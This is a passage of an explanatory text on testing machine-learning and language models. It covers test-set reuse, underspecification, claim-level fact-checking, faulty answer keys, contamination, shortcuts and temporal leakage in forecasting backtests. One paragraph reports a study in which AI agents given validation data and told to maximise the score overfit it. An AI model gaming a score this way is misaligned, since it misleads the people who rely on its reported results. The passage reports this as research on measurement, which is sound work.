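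Held-out scores can be inflated without anyone cheating. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held back half the records. Their imagined analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half. As an apparent precaution, the analyst kept only those whose correlation had the same direction in the held-out half, then combined 500 of them into a model. The model scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

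Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out data. It compares a model's training and held-out scores. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. In the experiment with random records, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

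Blum and Hardt's remedy for public leaderboards is the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on an ordinary leaderboard, but more slowly than the logarithm of that number under the Ladder. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the voting attack badly inflated scores on a Kaggle-style leaderboard but hardly affected the Ladder. As a simpler safeguard, Kaggle also keeps part of the test data private and uses it for the final ranking.

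### How much reuse matters in practice

When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real entries from the photo contest through the Ladder, the rankings barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Recht and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Following the original procedures as closely as they could, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain.

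The better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came out of the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, which means the second condition failed even though they had taken great care to meet it.

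Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings such as the learning rate on the test set, which textbooks forbid, with choosing them on separate data. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation from one run to the next. On CIFAR-10, 48% of runs showed no gain, nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings. Rankings barely changed as long as every model was tuned the same way. However, a developer who tunes on the test set when rivals do not still has an unfair advantage. The main experiments also tried only 30 settings per run.

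One explanation for the mild damage is that successful methods can be described briefly, so they can't carry much information about a particular test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that did machine-learning research on eight datasets. One agent improved a model by repeatedly checking its score on a validation set, held-out data used to guide development. A second agent received a description of the winning method, at most 32 tokens long, and no access to the validation set. It largely matched the first agent's results. The researchers then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, and short descriptions no longer reproduced the advantage.

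Leaderboards that rank models in many ways may also be more fragile than older ones. The Ladder works because few submissions beat its single record. With ten criteria, far more submissions can be the best at something, and each one reveals a little about the hidden data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two models. In some trials, the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. In those trials, the attacker took first place on the reused data but not on held-out data 95% of the time on average. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the figure was 49%. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

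The evidence is therefore reassuring when people try a moderate number of sensible ideas, but much less so when they search for whatever raises the score. AI agents make the second kind of search easy, which is a reason to keep some data that no agent can query. Public test questions may also end up in the training data, a problem called contamination.

### Equal scores, different models

A test can meet both conditions and still fail to distinguish two models that will behave very differently. Suppose every tall cup in the cup recordings is red and every short one is white. One model predicts from height and another from colour. Both get 900 of the 1,000 held-out recordings right and give the same answer on every one, so even a question-by-question comparison finds no difference.

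Then the robot moves to a kitchen where half the cups are short and red or tall and white. If height is what matters, the first model still scores 90%. The second gives the opposite answer from the first for those cups, so it gets only 10% of them right and scores 50% overall.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the held-out score do not determine which of many possible models training will produce. Even copies of the same design that start from different random weights can score alike on held-out data but behave differently under new conditions.

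The tester needs recordings in which a cup's colour does not predict its height. More recordings from the same laboratory would not help, but old recordings from another kitchen may include some. Without any such recordings, the tester can still train several copies of the model and compare their predictions for a short red cup. If the copies disagree, at least one must be wrong, but even if they agree, they may all be relying on colour, and somebody will have to push the cup to find out.

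## Choosing an answer key: benchmarks and written sources

A recording of a robot pushing a cup shows whether the cup fell, but a sentence such as "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" contains no evidence of whether it is true. To check it offline, a tester needs an answer key. This can be a document that mentions the bridge, or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that somebody has already answered.

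To check a single statement, the tester finds a source, such as the county's register of bridges, and compares the relevant passage with the claim. The passage may support or contradict the claim. If there is no relevant passage, the claim remains unresolved. Support is only as strong as the source is reliable, so a website that copied the claim from the model's own earlier answer adds no evidence.

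### Splitting a long answer into claims

A model can write an essay about the bridge in seconds, but as Jason Wei points out, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a procedure that many later tests follow:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "The Millbrook bridge, a steel bridge by Ada Cole, opened in 1931" becomes three: the bridge is steel, Cole designed it, and it opened in 1931.
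2. Retrieve passages about the subject from a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Judge whether the passages support each claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total. If the source supports two of the three, the answer scores 67%. A model's score is the average over all the answers it gave, leaving out the questions it declined.

Every claim counts equally. An answer with 19 correct details about the bridge's history and a wrong weight limit scores 95%, even though the limit may be the only detail that matters to a truck driver. Omissions also don't lower the score, so an answer that never mentions the limit can score 100%.

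Min and colleagues had people apply the procedure to biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but the cost of checking them is still useful to know. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 35 claims in about 155 words, and checking one biography cost $4, which paid for roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work.

Later tests replaced the people with software. In SAFE, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits the answer into claims, searches the web for each one and judges the results. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against a source, leaving out opinions and advice. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), it also uses neighbouring sentences. This context matters because no one can check "It opened in 1931" without knowing what "it" is.

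Checking takes even less work when the answers are prepared in advance. Wei notes that a tester who has the answer key to a competition problem can check any proposed answer at once. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used prepared questions for much of their test of 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 68.8%, scoring 83.8% on questions that call for web searches and 46.1% on questions about images.

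Scores have risen quickly since then. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that gives equal numbers of each scores 0. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored barely above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis has since listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54.

### Claims without a source, and sources without independence

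In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model then checked up to ten claims from each article it audited. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and had no relevant information on the other 30.5%.

The model's apparent accuracy therefore depends on how the tester counts the unsettled claims. Counting them as failures gives 68%, and leaving them out gives about 98% (68.4 divided by 69.6). The actual share of true claims could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The judge also saw only the Wikipedia article on the subject itself, so a true claim about Ada Cole's bridge that appears only in the article on Cole would count as unsettled.

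Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and conclude that such tests overstate what models know. The scores are not directly comparable, since every MMLU question has an answer in the key and many of the encyclopedia's claims do not. But the contrast does show that a fixed set of questions leaves much of a model's ordinary output untested. Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects.

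Sources can also be wrong. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, they found one case where Wikipedia contradicted itself and three where the human checkers had made a mistake. A citation did not show that a sentence was right either, since PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Copying is harder to notice because it raises the score. An encyclopedia that reproduced Wikipedia word for word would score 100% against Wikipedia, errors included. Saeed and Razniewski suspect similar copying in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. On a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, other researchers had put its similarity to Wikipedia at 0.46 to 0.49, against 0.26 for LLMpedia. The higher similarity suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since any two articles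 on the same person share names and dates. Checking against a source that the writer did not use avoids this problem. When Saeed and Razniewski searched beyond Wikipedia, they blocked Wikipedia and sites that mirror it.

### When the judge is wrong

A model that judges whether a source supports a claim also makes mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 28.6%.

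Suppose a judge mislabels supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, e. If the true share of supported claims is s, the judge will mark a share s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e as supported. With e at 10%, a model whose true score is 95% gets 86%, and one whose true score is 85% gets 78%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points, and with e at 28.6% it shrinks to about 4.

Real judges often err more in one direction. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge its own biographies without any documents, it rated 90.1% of the claims as supported, far more than the 58.3% that human judges did. With passages from Wikipedia, it rated 65.1% as supported. But agreement on the total is weak evidence of a good judge, because a judge that flipped a coin would have reported about 50%, which is closer to the human figure than 90.1% is. Testers therefore need to compare the judge's individual verdicts with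 the human ones.

People disagree about these verdicts too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 87.8% of 49 claims. Model judges matched one of those annotators on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger sample, so the best judge agreed with that annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other.

Testers compare judges on collections of claims that people have already labelled, but some of these labels are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 such collections and found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 items too ambiguous to label (9.1%). In one ambiguous item, the document mentioned "United" and the claim mentioned the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United that some readers may not know. After the labels were corrected and the ambiguous items removed,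 a specialised judge called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. The true number of errors is probably higher, because people reviewed only 344 items, all of which had a label that at least one model disagreed with.

### Does the benchmark measure what its name promises?

Even a perfect answer key is no help if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that its questions don't measure what they are supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are rough, because reviewers agreed only moderately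 when two of them read the same paper.

One of their examples is an exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with awkward ones. A benchmark called "mathematical reasoning" that borrows these questions would miss a model's failures on awkward numbers.

The scoring rule can also change what a test measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety measure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when another Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56%. Neither score shows how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second treats a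 refusal the same as a wrong answer.

### Errors in the answer key

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks and traced 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to their causes. In 194 cases, the benchmark's answer key was wrong or the question lacked necessary information. In 95 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. The other 19 were real errors by the model.

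Some of the faults were elementary. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two conventions to use, though they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed, so these counts don't give the benchmarks' error rates. But they checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and found 30 defective. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but that comparison is weaker because only 116 of the 202 questions remained. *HLE-Verified* (2026)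 covers the whole exam. Its reviewers confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Much smaller error rates in the answer key matter once models are good. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A perfect model scores 95%, because the grader marks its correct answers to those 50 questions as wrong. A second model makes 10 mistakes on the other 950 questions but gives the key's wrong answer on 20 of the 50. It scores 940 + 20 = 960, or 96%, which is higher than the perfect model's score even though it made at least 30 mistakes.

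A model that scores 95% against this key could be right on 90% to 100% of the questions. At the low end, it matches all 50 of the key's errors and gets 900 sound questions right. At the high end, it gets every question right. A model that scores 94% could be right on 89% to 99%, so a tester can't tell from the scores alone which model is better. Adding more questions from the same source doesn't help if the key is wrong on 5% of those too. The ranking is usually still correct if neither model tends to repeat the key's errors, but a tester can't assume this without examining those errors.

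Selecting hard questions increases the share of errors in the answer key. Developers often make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that current models fail, but a model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a second set of human labels. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images for which all 66 image classifiers were marked wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong. Guo's numbers imply that this filter kept about 21% of the mislabelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

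Careful review can offset the labeling errors that can come from selecting items models get wrong. People checked the images in ImageNet-A, a harder set of images that models had misclassified, and Guo's audit found wrong labels on about 10% of them, no more than in ImageNet itself. For the part of FACTS that tests models' memory, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five models had failed, then had three people verify each answer.

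### Contamination

A model that scores above 95% against a key that is 5% wrong must have given some of the key's wrong answers. It may have learned a common misconception that the key's writer also held, or it may have been trained on the key itself. Training on the key, known as contamination, turns a test of knowledge or reasoning into a test of memory. *Measuring what Matters* warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, because benchmarks circulate on the web and developers train on web text.

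The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the questions. But outsiders rarely have access to that data, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Benchmark authors can make the search easier by adding a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to their files. A model that can complete the code was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, though a model that can't may still have been trained on a copy of the questions without the code.

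Outsiders can instead write new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 95% on 1,000 old questions and 87% on 1,000 new ones. The margin of error on the 8-point drop is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain it. But the new questions may be harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their new ImageNet test. Outsiders can check this by giving both sets to a model trained before the old questions were published. The new questions are probably harder if its score also drops 8 points, but contamination is the better explanation if its score hardly changes. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and consider contamination the likely reason.

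Rewriting the old questions keeps the difficulty closer to constant. A tester can change the names and numbers in a problem and work out the new answer. A model that had memorised only the original answer would then fail, but one that had memorised the method would still pass. The test may therefore be good enough to check a claim that the model can solve problems of this type, but not a claim that it can find methods for itself.

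Keeping questions private prevents the leak. Cheng and colleagues published half of their recall questions and kept the other 1,052 private, and Kaggle runs every model on both halves. A much higher score on the public half would suggest a leak. But privacy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find. Ansari and colleagues could not see the official answers to CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, so their experts had to derive their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those answers on 56 of the problems, before anyone had repaired a question. The official system had given it 32.3% on the full 70. Most of the gap probably came from the grading, but nobody without access to the official answers could confirm this.

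Regularly replacing the questions gives them less time to leak, but each new batch needs checking and may be harder or easier than the last. Questions about events after a model's training cutoff give further protection, provided the model can't look up the answers during the test.

It is often hard to tell how much contamination has contributed to a score. On the corrected physics benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90% to 95% on the three that drew on public exercises and exams, and 79% to 88% on the three that experts wrote from scratch. The gap could come from contamination of the public questions or from the expert-written questions being harder.

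### Shortcuts and minimal pairs

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen by using a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Suppose a benchmark shows 1,000 videos of a robot about to push a cup and asks whether the cup will topple. If 80% of the tall cups topple and 80% of the short ones stay up, a model that uses only height scores 80% without learning anything about how pushing affects a cup.

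The remedy is to test with minimal pairs, two nearly identical items with opposite answers, and to give credit only if the model gets both right. For example, the robot pushes a tall cup near the rim in one video and the cup topples, while in the other it pushes the same cup near the base and the cup slides. The model that relies only on height gives the same answer twice, so it gets half of the videos right but none of the pairs. A model that answers at random gets a quarter of the pairs. One that reliably answers 40% of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest gets 70% of the videos but only 55% of the pairs.

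Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) applies this method to physical reasoning. It pairs similar videos that have the same question but opposite answers, and a model has to get both right.

Pairs rule out only cues that are the same in both items. If the robot's arm always casts a longer shadow when it pushes near the rim, a model could answer from the shadow. Good pairs are also hard to make. Guo notes that about 40% of the candidate pairs for NaturalBench, which pairs images with captions, were discarded because one caption could describe both images. Cups in a kitchen don't come in balanced pairs, so the share of pairs a model gets right doesn't estimate how often it will be right there.

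### Deciding whether a score supports a claim

Suppose a developer claims, "Our model answers graduate-level physics questions more reliably than its rival," and cites scores of 94% and 92% on a public benchmark of 1,000 questions. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the questions with the claim. If every question has a single final answer, the score says little about research. Ansari and colleagues found near-perfect results on such questions, yet the AI agents they tried on several open problems in theoretical physics had not fully solved any of them.
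2. Find out how the developer handled refusals, tools and repeated attempts. On the corrected physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts but averaged 78.7% per attempt. A claim about reliability needs the second figure.
3. Have an expert check a random sample of the answer key, including questions that both models apparently got right. If the key were 5% wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 2%, the size of the lead, takes a clean sample of about 150.
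4. Test both models on new, private or rewritten questions.
5. Look for shortcuts. Give the models the answer options without the questions, and see whether they still beat chance. Where possible, write minimal pairs.
6. Check that the lead is larger than the sampling error.

If the lead disappears on the new questions, the tester should claim only that both models answer questions of this kind about equally well.

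## Testing predictions on events that have already happened

A county wants to know how well a model predicts which bridges will have to close to heavy trucks in the next six months. The outcomes aren't known yet, but the county has records of past closures. In a backtest, a tester asks the model to predict those past closures as if from an earlier date. The test gives a result at once, but the result is only meaningful if the model has no information from after that date. Testers call it temporal leakage when the model has such information.

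### How to run a backtest

A tester working in December 2026 could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an as-of date, such as 1 January 2026, that is later than the model's training cutoff.
2. Write questions that someone could have asked on that date and that records can now answer, such as "Will the county close the Millbrook bridge to heavy trucks before 1 July 2026?"
3. Restrict what the model can read to documents that existed on the as-of date. It may see the 2025 inspection reports but no news from March 2026.
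4. Ask for a probability on each question and compute the Brier score. Compare it with the score of a simple baseline, such as the share of similar bridges that closed in earlier years, and with any forecasts that people made at the time.
5. Repeat the test with other as-of dates.

The last step guards against luck, because many events in one period depend on the same few causes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of questions about 2025 asked as of September 2024, before the US presidential election. Suppose that 100 answers depend entirely on who wins, and that each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and scores 0.25. A reckless one picks a winner, answers 90% or 10% accordingly, and scores 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. It averages 0.41, which is far worse,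 but half the time it easily beats the honest forecaster. If a leaderboard includes a reckless model betting on each candidate, one of them is certain to beat every honest model. A second as-of date, after the election, would give that model no such advantage.

### Questions that give away their answers

The tester already knows what happened when choosing the questions, and the choice can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can grade the answer only if the discovery has already happened, so the answer must be yes.

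Real questions have the same flaw. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could have confirmed only a "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025). A model that realises it is taking a backtest needs no forecasting skill to answer them. Testers can avoid this problem by using a question only if they could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. In December 2026, for example, they could ask whether something happened before 1 July 2026, but not whether it will happen before 2036.

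Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports leak their answers in another way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues (2025) asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Dai and colleagues added altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right by using shortcuts.

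News reports also leave things out. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a tester who writes questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn. That would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero. A backtest built from news can therefore contain too few little-reported failures, as well as too many strange incidents.

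### Search results from after the as-of date

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. Search engines let a tester exclude pages published after a given date, but the filter is unreliable. Sites update pages without changing the date, old articles carry new sidebars and comments, and some dates are wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

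The order of search results can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 ranked pages about US politics near the top, although most people only came to associate that date with politics after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that information from after the cutoff dates shaped these rankings, but they can't prove it.

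Deleting every page that mentions a later event does not fully solve the problem. An earlier version of a deleted page might have contained a rumour that would have misled a forecaster at the time. Without that rumour, the model gets cleaner evidence than anyone had then. Financial databases can create the same problem by replacing original figures with corrected ones. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures that investors saw.

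A safer method is to save copies of documents as they stood on each date and search them with a simple word-matching program, which can't draw on later knowledge. The search will be worse, so the test may underestimate the system. Companies that build forecasting bots already rerun them on snapshots of past data to see how changing the instructions would have altered the predictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers who do this have to compute the final score on events they have not used.

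### What the weights already contain

Even a model that cannot search may have the outcome in its weights if its training data run past the as-of date. Testers therefore rely on the developer's stated training cutoff, but developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and the dates can be off by months.

OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. But the result shows that a model's denial that an event is on record is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

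The release date is a safer limit, because the weights can't contain anything later. The tester also has to check the developer's standing instructions to the model, which can include later information. Another problem is that many backtest questions come from public forecasting sites, where people had been posting probabilities for months before the as-of date, so a model that matches the crowd's forecasts may have copied them.

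Such leaks have cast doubt on published results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on 177 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The model's lead depended on a final step that rescaled its probabilities but not the crowd's. Without that step, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. A critic later reported that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions, and the search tool may have leaked some of the answers.

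### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff does not work

A standard way to look for leakage is to compare the model's score on events before its training cutoff with its score on later events. If the model does much better on the earlier events, it may have memorised them.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on questions whose outcomes could not have been in the training data. For each of five leading models, they used only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier score with the human crowd's on each half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061. The check would therefore have wrongly indicated that all four had memorised outcomes.

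The likely cause is legitimate knowledge of recent events. A model with training data up to December may have learned that inspectors found cracks in a bridge in November. That would help a lot with a question about the bridge in February, but much less with one about the following winter. Such knowledge becomes less useful further past the cutoff, and the model can't have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff, so both knowledge of recent events and memorised outcomes produce better scores on earlier questions.

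Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of backtest data can separate a model's forecasting skill from its gain from leaked outcomes. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.12 on events before its cutoff. That equals the score it would have had without leaks, minus the improvement from leaks. It could be 0.12 minus 0, 0.18 minus 0.06, or 0.24 minus 0.12, and the recorded forecasts and outcomes would be identical in all three cases. More questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely but wouldn't show which case is true. Outcomes after the cutoff can't leak, so the score on those events reflects skill alone. But skill can change over time in any way, so the later score doesn't determine what the earlier one would have been without leaks.

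Since the worst possible Brier score is 1, a model that scores 0.12 could have gained anything from 0 to 0.88 from leakage. A tester can narrow the range by assuming that, without leakage, the model would do no worse than someone who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. The gain is then at most 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13, which is still more than the score itself. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

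### How much a partial leak is worth

A model need not remember an outcome outright to benefit. It may have picked up only a hint, such as a later article that describes the detour around the bridge. Zhang and Stadie model this as a pull from the honest forecast towards the truth. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leak to 1 for complete recall, the forecast becomes

(1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

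Suppose a model that didn't know the outcome would have given 60% to an event that then happened. Its squared error would be (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A leak of half strength moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, and the error falls to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. In general, a leak of strength w, where w = 1 is complete recall, multiplies the distance to the truth by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)². The share of the error removed is therefore 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w), which is 51% for a leak of strength 0.3.

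A leak improves a model's score more when the outcome was surprising. If the model would have given an event a 95% chance without the leak, and the event happened, its squared error would have been only 0.0025, so even complete recall could reduce the error by no more than that. If it would have given the event a 10% chance, the error would have been 0.81, and a leak that moved the forecast halfway to the truth would reduce it by about 0.61. That is as large as the total reduction from complete recall of more than 240 of the predictable events. A tester who learns that 5% of the questions leaked therefore knows little about how much the score was distorted without knowing which questions they were.

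### Measuring the leak

To measure leakage, the tester needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

The first is a known cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually for later events, but the model can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff. If its error rises slowly on both sides of the date and jumps by 0.05 at the date, the jump is evidence of leakage. The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, and may understate it even there, because articles about an event take time to appear online and the last outcomes before the cutoff may hardly appear in the training data.

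The second source is a comparison model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's error is 0.060 lower on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the comparison model's is 0.045 lower. If legitimate knowledge fades equally fast in both, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.015. The comparison model can be less accurate overall, but it has to lose accuracy over time in the same way, which rules out a model too weak to make much use of recent news. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B against GPT-5, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

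They checked the methods by planting a leak in one of two copies of a model. Both copies were trained on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. A single report improved that copy's Brier score on the question by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. Questions without reports showed no gain. The first method also found a jump of 0.052 at the right date, but this was about twice the average gain on the questions with planted reports. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy that saw them learned to favor "no" in general, which made it worse on later questions and enlarged the jump. A jump is therefore better evidence that a leak exists than of how large it is.

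The findings on real models were mostly negative. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with models from other companies. GPT-5.5 did show a significant jump of 0.078 when Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes existed, but only 60 of the questions in that comparison fell before the cutoff.

The negative findings don't rule out smaller leaks, because the comparisons could reliably detect a leak only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the best AI systems trailed expert human forecasters by 0.017 on one benchmark in January 2026. A leak three times as large as that gap might go undetected, so a backtest that passes these checks could still rank a model and a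 group of experts in the wrong order.

### Models trained only on old text

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the events. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion weights (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, so nearly a century of recorded history comes after its training data.

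Researchers gave the model talkie almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured how surprising the text was, given the model's predictions. They used the same penalty as in training, expressed in bits per byte. At one bit per byte, the model gives each successive character a probability of about one half. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

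The probability a model assigns to a description of an event measures its foresight only indirectly. A sentence about Sputnik contains a name that nobody in 1930 could have guessed, so even a model that had given satellites a high probability would give the sentence a low one. Scoring forecasts requires questions written in the language of 1930 with a deadline, such as whether a rocket will put an object into orbit before 1960.

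To separate the effects of old text and model design, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages got only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

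Keeping later text out is also difficult. Library records contain wrong dates, and a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but when they asked talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected president in 1932, and listed several New Deal laws. Its answer gave 1937 as the year he left office, eight years too early, so the leak was partial. The model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such models are free of contamination only if the filter works, though Levine and colleagues describe them as free of contamination by construction.

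These traces don't always appear in a model's answers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about a second world war, answered that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." As with GPT-4o and the meeting with Xi, one ignorant answer does not show that the model lacks the information. It also does not show that talkie forecasts badly, since many well-informed people in 1930 believed the same. Judging its forecasts would require asking it for probabilities on many questions.

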